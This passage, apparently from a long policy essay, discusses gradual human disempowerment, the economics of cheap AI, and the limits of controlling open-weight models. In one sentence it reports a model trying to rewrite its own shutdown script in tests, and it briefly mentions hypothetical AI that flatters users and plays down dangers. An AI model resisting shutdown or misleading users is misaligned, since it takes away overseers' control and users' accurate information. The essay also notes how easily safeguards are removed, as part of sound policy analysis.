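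Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In their more extreme outcome, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the extreme case as a chain in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to pay for basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, by ensuring that people's needs are still met.

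### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments funded by oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because their revenue doesn't depend on a productive population. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people, and unlike oil, AI wouldn't run out.

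Resource-rich countries have turned out very differently from one another, however. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend more on welfare to stay in power. This supports the argument about leverage, since AI surveillance and automated police could remove that threat.

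Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A commenter in an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The commenter also doubts that AI progress would stop exactly where AI can do every job but isn't yet dangerous in itself. If progress continued past that point, the danger from AI itself might be a bigger problem than neglect by rulers.

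### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, makes the strongest objection to the idea that all of humanity would lose control. If AI systems earn no wages, everything they produce is income for the people who own the factories and data centres. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. The heads of the leading countries and AI companies could also ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree to stop.

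This defence assumes that AI does roughly what its makers intend. If so, the post's guess is that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asks for a concrete story in which nobody benefits. The critic asks why no politician would win by promising to stop if people were starving while the economy built monuments to AI. One of the paper's authors replies that legal rights for AI are probably the most important weak point, since an AI system that could own property would no longer earn money only for people.

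Owning something in name also doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue on behalf of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example supports the claim that formal power can become empty. It gives less support to the claim that this happens quietly, because English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

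In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that people would fight back. He points out that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. He notes that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps cushioning job losses better than the United States.

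Resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption could come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

The objection that some people would stay in charge is convincing, but it isn't very reassuring for everyone else. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, focuses less on poverty than on the danger of a society that can never change. In its best case, the world resembles a richer, more unequal Norway in which everyone lives well but people without capital can't affect anything beyond their own social circle. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The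 World*, which discusses the essay, considers a more extreme version in which a few immortal trillionaires own most of the universe for ever. Whether a comfortable life without influence counts as a drastic loss of humanity's potential is a question of values that economics can't answer.

Such a society might also be less permanent than the essay suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost their dominance to industrialists. Rapid change can make old fortunes worth much less, although ordinary workers don't necessarily gain what the old owners lose.

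### What local models change

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines extreme concentration of power as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome). In one scenario, advanced AI stays expensive and a few government-backed companies control it. These companies buy up energy suppliers, land and logistics firms, and can punish a country by cutting off its AI, much as a union can by calling a national strike.

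Carvalho then considers what would happen if human-level AI were cheap enough for individuals to run on their own computers. No company could threaten to cut them off, and every country could have its own system. In this case, spreading AI also spreads power. A small country that has already downloaded the weights doesn't have to worry about a foreign provider's government, as it would if it depended on that provider.

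He thinks this would reduce the risk of concentration without removing it. Google, Amazon and Facebook became dominant by building services on an internet that anyone could use. A company with a slightly better service built on a free model could grow even faster, because it wouldn't need to hire anyone.

The loss of workers' bargaining power doesn't depend on who sells the AI. An employer can replace a worker with a free model as easily as with an expensive one, and at lower cost. Open weights therefore reduce the power of AI companies but may speed up the loss of the power people get from their work.

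The essay on capital argues that the owners of physical resources are more likely to gain instead. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. But anyone with enough chips can run a copy of an AI researcher. When all competitors can have the same talent, the one with the most chips, factories and land is more likely to win. A mining company would keep the advantage of owning a mine even if the shopkeeper downloaded the same model.

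Local models could still help people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent individuals, and better tools for bargaining together. People would have more reason to trust a delegate that ran on their own machine, because a company couldn't secretly change it to suit an advertiser or a government. But a government would have more computing power than they do, and probably a better model.

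Dispersal also makes it harder to agree on limits. The reassuring case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on a few dozen powerful people reaching a deal. The post's attempt at the most plausible story in which everyone loses involves about 20 frontier developers and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. They compete by offering AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers. Open weights bring the world closer to that story, because many more companies can adapt a model than can train one.

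### Two countries with the same free model

Suppose two countries have equal populations. Upland has mines, power stations and factories that make $200 billion of goods a year. Lowland has few natural resources but many engineers, designers and programmers. Upland's factories can't run without their work, so Upland pays Lowland $100 billion a year for it. Lowland spends that money on Upland's fuel, metal and machines.

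Then someone publishes a model that can do all of Lowland's work, and both countries download it on the same day. Upland can now do the work itself for $2 billion of computing, so Lowland can't charge more than that. Lowland's income from Upland falls by 98%, even though its AI is as good as Upland's. Lowland's people get free software, teaching and medical advice at home, but they can't trade these for copper or fuel.

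Lowland also loses its bargaining power. A strike by its engineers would once have closed Upland's factories, but now it would do Upland almost no harm. Nobody can take Lowland's model away, but Upland can stop selling Lowland graphics cards and spare parts.

War becomes more tempting for Lowland because it has less to lose. If defeat would end all trade between them, attacking pays when:

chance of victory × value of captured output − cost of war > income from peace

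Suppose the war would cost the equivalent of $30 billion a year.

| | Before the free model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowland's yearly income from Upland | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly output Lowland could capture, after computing costs | $200 billion | $198 billion |
| Chance of victory at which attacking starts to pay | 65% | 16% |

Automation may also make captured industries easier to use. An invader who captures a country of skilled workers needs their cooperation, but an automated mine can keep running under a new owner if the defenders don't disable it.

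To keep the peace, Upland can spend some of its extra $98 billion a year on automated weapons to push Lowland's chance of victory below 16%, or it can share the money with Lowland. If Lowland had a 30% chance of winning, an attack would be worth $29.4 billion a year to it. Upland could make peace the better choice for Lowland by paying it about $28 billion a year, less than a third of Upland's gain, on top of the $2 billion Lowland already has.

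A deal could still fail. Lowland may not believe that Upland will keep paying once Upland's army is much stronger, so it might attack while it still has a chance of winning. The two governments might also disagree about who would win a war. Shared ownership is somewhat safer than a yearly gift. If Lowland's pension funds already owned a quarter of Upland's factories, they would receive about $50 billion a year, replacing roughly half of the lost income. But this works only if Upland respects foreigners' property, which it no longer has an economic reason to do.

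Upland's own people face a similar problem. If robots run the mines, the miners have no more leverage over the mine owners than Lowland's engineers do.

No real country has everything that Upland has. China refines most of the world's rare earths, but the most advanced chips come from elsewhere, so the big powers still need each other. Poor countries are more exposed. Carvalho expects that control of critical resources such as rare minerals could be almost their only remaining bargaining power, but ore is worth much less to a country that can't refine it. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, also discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Many poor countries have grown by offering manufacturers cheap labor, and manufacturers would have less reason to move automated factories there.

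### When competition for resources becomes existential

Competition for materials could lead to war between states, to machines pricing people out of land and energy, or to environmental ruin. Each would happen in a different way and need different conditions to become an existential catastrophe.

**War between states.** Resource shortages have helped cause major wars. In 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut off its exports. Within months Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, but the world recovered. A war over resources would be existential only if it escalated to weapons that could kill nearly everyone or prevent recovery, or if it left a victor who could rule permanently. Cheap AI might make such a war more likely, but the weapons would be the direct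 cause of the catastrophe. Arms control and reliable trade would therefore reduce the danger even if materials stayed scarce.

**Machines outbidding people.** Competition from machines for land and energy would threaten humanity only if three things were true almost everywhere at once: most people had neither wages nor property, governments refused to support them, and the machine economy demanded nearly all the available land or energy. Solar power for the world's data centres in 2030 would need less than 0.1% of cropland, so demand would have to double about ten more times to use all of it. That would take around 50 years at the growth rate expected for 2025 to 2030, or ten years if AI demand doubled every year. Governments could forbid converting farmland, as many already do through planning rules. The danger is therefore mainly political, because the people who need such rules must have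 enough power to get and keep them.

**Environmental damage.** Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AGI and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He expects automated industries to become able to sustain an economy that doesn't need humans. His estimate is a personal judgement, but a simple calculation shows how a machine economy could harm people even without emitting carbon dioxide.

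The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and almost all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4. If machines used 100 times as much energy as the world does now and got it from nuclear power, their waste heat would warm the planet about as much as that doubling. At 1,000 times current use, much of the Earth would probably be too hot for people, though perhaps not for machines. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take more than 200 years to reach that level.

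The owners of these machines would still need air, water and a tolerable climate. If a small group of people held all the power, they would have a strong reason to stop before the damage killed them, though perhaps not before it killed many others. Greed or inequality would therefore lead to extinction by this route only if no person could stop the machines, or if rival owners kept expanding because none trusted the others to stop.

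### What ownership, taxes and redistribution could prevent

A rich world could feed everyone with a small share of its output. Paying every person on Earth $1,000 a year would cost about $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of what the world produces today. The payments would have to keep pace with the prices of food, housing and energy. If automation tripled both those prices and output, maintaining the same standard of living would still cost about 7% of output.

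Secure property rights protect people who already own something. A family that owns farmland, for example, doesn't have to outbid a data centre for it. But property rights do nothing for people who own only their labour, and they would also protect the fortunes of the few who own most of the machines. For this reason, *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to give everyone a share, which differ mainly in how much control over capital people get.

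| Proposal | What people receive | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Only their vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets that the state owns | Their vote, and company decisions through the state |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Their votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares in equipment that they can shut down | The machines directly |

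A kill switch would let people stop some of the machines, as a strike stops work today. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to illustrate the principle and warn that it would be very dangerous if done badly. People can already switch off their home computers, but doing so puts no pressure on anyone else. To replace the leverage of a strike, they would need control over machines that others depend on.

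Trammell and Ho also question whether people need such leverage. Nearly every rich country supports many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value. This is good evidence that states can support people they don't need economically, but weaker evidence that they would support almost everyone, since today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Democracy is the most obvious safeguard, though only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, according to the essay on capital.

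Raising the money through taxes could be difficult. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can fully replace workers, a steep worldwide tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous. Without a worldwide agreement, owners could move their assets to countries with lower taxes. Carvalho adds that rich families might largely stop buying and selling. A family with a car factory now pays taxes on its profits, wages and shopping. If it instead used the factory to build robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

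Local models would make this kind of self-sufficiency easier, because the robots wouldn't need a paid AI service. But if land, mines and power stations become the main sources of income, governments will find that income easier to tax, because these assets can't move abroad and are hard to hide. Carvalho's family would owe a tax on the value of its land even if it never sold anything. Such a tax would help a country like Lowland less, because it has little on its own territory to tax and no right to tax Upland.

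Imas told Patel that he worries more about slow job losses than rapid ones. He said a rapid rise in unemployment of just 2 to 3 percentage points would become a national emergency, and that governments showed during the Covid pandemic how quickly they can send people money. Automation of American telephone exchanges, by contrast, replaced human operators over about 20 years from 1920. Many operators found other work at lower pay, and no single moment forced the government to act.

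## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Taxes and welfare could soften the economic effects of local AI, but they wouldn't stop anyone from misusing a model. Governments and companies can try to prevent misuse at six points: training, the decision to publish, distribution, hardware sales, use, and society's defences against harm. Once someone is running a model at home, it is too late to change how that model was trained or whether it was published, and measures at the other four points can limit only part of what that person does with it.

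A hosted model is much easier to control, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

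Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the order seemed to rest on one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen this method find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to DW, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with officials, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Whether or not the order was justified, it took effect almost at once, and the government could reverse it within three weeks.

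If the department had instead ordered Meta to withdraw Muse Glimmer, Meta could have taken down its download page. But the shopkeeper's copy would have kept working, and she might never have heard about the order.

### Training and compute thresholds

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large data centres, so governments can find the developers and set conditions. For example, they can require safety tests or ask developers to leave hazardous material out of the training data. Leaving it out is one of the few safeguards that remain when a model runs on a home computer.

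Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses 10^26. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The difficulty is that the same capability needs less compute each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months:

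compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ 2^(months ÷ 8)

A model that takes 2 × 10^25 calculations to train today is at twice the EU threshold. If the number of calculations needed to reach the same capability halves every 8 months, an equally capable model would take about 2.5 × 10^24 two years later, a quarter of the threshold. That is roughly what it takes to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and a model of that size fits on a gaming card. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the fall over two years could be anywhere from 3-fold to 28-fold.

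Regulators could keep lowering the training-compute threshold so that it still covers a given dangerous capability, but the rules would then apply to more small companies and universities. If they raise it to cover only the most advanced models, the rules will stop covering older capabilities that are still dangerous. Training compute also excludes the computing a reasoning model does when someone uses it. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide whom to inspect first, but a poor way to contain a capability for long.

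### The decision to publish

A developer can still stop a finished model from spreading by keeping the weights private. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide to deciding whether to release weights.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to test the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights. Testers should retrain the model for misuse, edit its weights and remove its refusals, then compare the result with tools that people already have. Outside auditors need full access to the weights to run these tests properly. The tests cover the worst case because safeguards are easy to remove. Some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples.

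Developers then judge where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst and how well society could cope. The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after hostile retraining | Full weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra protection | In stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | None until the developer reduces the risk |

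Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security companies tested it first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start but did not remove the model's hacking ability, as the later Firefox experiment showed.

Sharing weights with approved users works only while all of them keep the files private. If 1,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Meta's first LLaMA leaked this way within about a week of its release. Hosted access is safer for the yellow zone because the developer keeps the files.

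Tse and colleagues also ask developers to count the benefits of publication, including outside scrutiny, safety research, privacy, adaptation to neglected languages and a wider spread of power. They offer no common scale for comparing benefits with risks, so a company that wants to publish can weigh the benefits heavily. They also recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. Lighter checks make sense if closed models already offer everyone the same help, but not if they refuse dangerous requests that the open model would answer.

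DeepSeek adopted a similar policy on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosted access and open weights now need separate approvals, and DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open and closed models. About a week earlier, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Home users normally run the model without those safeguards, so approval for hosted use is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

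### Current rules in the EU, the US and China

The EU allows companies to publish weights. Open models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from some of the AI Act's paperwork, although their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have already been published, this would only stop new official downloads.

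EU rules can also apply to someone who changes a model substantially. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a change is substantial when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 2.7 × 10^24 calculations to train, a third is 9 × 10^23. An RTX 5090 does about 5 × 10^19 calculations in a week, which can be enough to remove a small model's refusals but is less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold. The threshold therefore covers companies that largely rebuild a model, but not changes that need little compute and make misuse easier.

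The Biden administration introduced export controls on advanced closed weights in January 2025 but exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In 2026, officials considered acting against Chinese open models, partly because American companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over the distillation accusations, but it also describes narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

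A US law requiring permission to publish weights might also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

China has moved further towards controlling publication. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November and required companies to start registering exports of these technologies immediately and continue until the final list takes effect.

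The draft is fairly permissive toward open models. In answers to reporters, the ministry said that technology already made public would be exempt and that new open releases would get automatic licences. Hosted services and lightweight models running on users' own devices would be outside the controls on large models. But the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and it's unclear whether that would include a general model that can write exploits. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account that *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites.

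*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous. Licences are automatic for now, but the new licensing system would give the government a ready-made way to refuse them.

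### The argument over restricting publication

One especially good argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a private model later but can't take back a published one. Suppose publishing a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing $300 billion in damage. Waiting six months loses $5 billion in benefits. If testing during that time has an 80% chance of finding a real danger, and the developer would then keep the model private, waiting prevents an expected $12 billion in damage.

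Waiting to publish a model prevents less harm if someone else publishes an equally capable one in the meantime. The damage can then happen anyway, and the main effect of waiting is that the developer loses users. Just Security argues that if American companies stopped publishing, many governments, universities and startups would build on Chinese models instead, because most can't build a frontier model themselves. The case for waiting is strongest when the model is well ahead of other open models or when the main developers agree to wait together.

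Restricting open-weight models also leaves more power with the companies that own closed models, and with governments that can order them to cut people off. The June order interrupted service for users who had done nothing wrong, a risk that people with downloaded models don't face.

Policymakers have options between banning open models and leaving them alone. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also look for a path between full openness and full closure.

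Governments could also require too much openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that keeps its fee low so that customers build up experience with its model and stay. If the law makes the developer disclose everything that would help customers switch, the developer may stop trying to keep them and raise its fee now. Customers can then be worse off than with partial openness.

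### Downloads and graphics cards

After publication, download sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope can remove a model or ask users for identification, which would stop some casual users. But people copy and modify popular models quickly, and the shopkeeper's 16.8 GB file would fit on an ordinary USB stick. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Xu and colleagues. Tse and colleagues note that usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy of a model.

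Another article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

Companies that rent out computing are better placed to carry out such checks when the model is very large. Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, so most depend on a host that can identify customers, watch for attacks and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. This control weakens as smaller models, which more people can run themselves, approach the large ones in capability.

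Controls on hardware sales can make it harder to train a frontier model or run thousands of agents, but millions of people already own gaming cards that can run a useful model.

Rules can also restrict the wrong feature of a chip. In 2023 the US restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China because of its calculating speed. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which calculates somewhat more slowly but has the same memory capacity and bandwidth. Since bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text on a home computer, the two cards should be nearly equally fast for a single user.

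Future chips could require a digital key to run certain models. Tse and colleagues describe research on encrypted weights and keys held by graphics chips, but nobody has demonstrated these methods on a frontier model. They also wouldn't affect cards already in people's homes or unencrypted weights already on their disks.

### Monitoring private computers

To control what people do with a model at home, a government would have to monitor their machines. It could require graphics drivers to report AI workloads, or make operating systems search for banned model files. A simple file search would miss altered copies, and an owner could disconnect the computer or install different software. To monitor use reliably, the government would have to examine people's prompts and the model's answers, including medical questions, private letters and company secrets.

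It would also flag many innocent people. Suppose 10 million people run local models and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that detects 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Police would have to investigate more than 100 innocent people for each attacker they found, and the most careful attackers would be among the 10 the system missed.

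Much narrower monitoring has met strong opposition. In 2021 Apple proposed that iPhones check each photo against known images of child abuse before uploading it to Apple's cloud service. Privacy researchers warned that governments could make Apple search for other material, and the company dropped the plan in 2022. Searching people's conversations with an AI model for dangerous content would be more intrusive and less accurate, because there is no fixed list of files to match.

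Bostrom considers the most extreme version, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and officials watch for signs of an attack. He uses it to show what it might take to prevent every catastrophe if a few people could destroy civilisation, and he warns that such a system could support a lasting tyranny. Few people propose this for today's models, whose known dangers are far too small to justify it.

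Governments can instead watch for harmful actions outside the computer. Banks can block suspicious payments, websites can limit automated logins, and companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences. These controls work whichever model the attacker uses. According to Webster, for example, Chinese officials are probably not very worried that dissidents will run open models, because reaching many people online in China requires identity checks on closely monitored platforms. The example also shows that monitoring people's actions can threaten privacy and become oppressive.

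### Preparing before a capability spreads

If society can't stop a capability from spreading, it can still use the time before the capability spreads. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is usually such a period. When training becomes cheaper, more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), but each developer can also build something better with the same budget (the performance effect).

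Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. In three years it will cost $12.5 million, so many more organisations could afford it. A company that spends $100 million then will get a model that would cost $800 million to train today. The largest developers can therefore keep their lead even as older capabilities spread. Open weights spread access even faster, because most people never have to pay for training.

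A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains dangerous after better models appear. But large developers have a lead, so they will usually discover new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues therefore want them to test for these dangers and share what they learn with governments.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to contain capabilities permanently would require ever more intrusive controls as the compute needed for them falls, and that governments would do better to use the buffer to strengthen defences.

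In October 2026, the buffer for hacking was about six or seven months, according to Epoch AI's estimate for open models of any size. It is probably longer for models that fit on a gaming card. The table shows roughly what defenders could do in that time.

| Area | Feasible in six or seven months | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Popular software | Search the code with the best closed models and fix the flaws | Rewrite old programs with unsafe designs |
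| Updates | Release fixes more often and install them automatically | Reach every neglected router, server and medical device |
| Power and water | Disconnect control systems from the internet and practise manual operation | Replace control equipment built to last for decades |
| Staff | Teach existing security teams to use AI | Train enough new specialists for small organisations |

Mozilla's hundreds of Firefox fixes show that the first row is realistic for a well-run project. Getting fixes onto people's machines is harder. If owners updated half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, one in eight would still be vulnerable after six months, or 1.25 million out of 10 million.

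The buffer is useful only if defenders can use the stronger models during it. The June order cut off their access to Fable for almost three weeks, about a tenth of a six- or seven-month lead, although the government let some American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again before the end of June. Restricting a closed model can therefore shorten the period when it could help defenders most. Giving hospitals, water companies and maintainers of widely used software early access would lengthen it.

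Future buffers may also be shorter. The measured lag is an average, and an open model could match one dangerous skill much sooner than the rest. Defenders would be safer starting with measures that help against any attacker, such as offline backups that let a hospital restore its records after a break-in.
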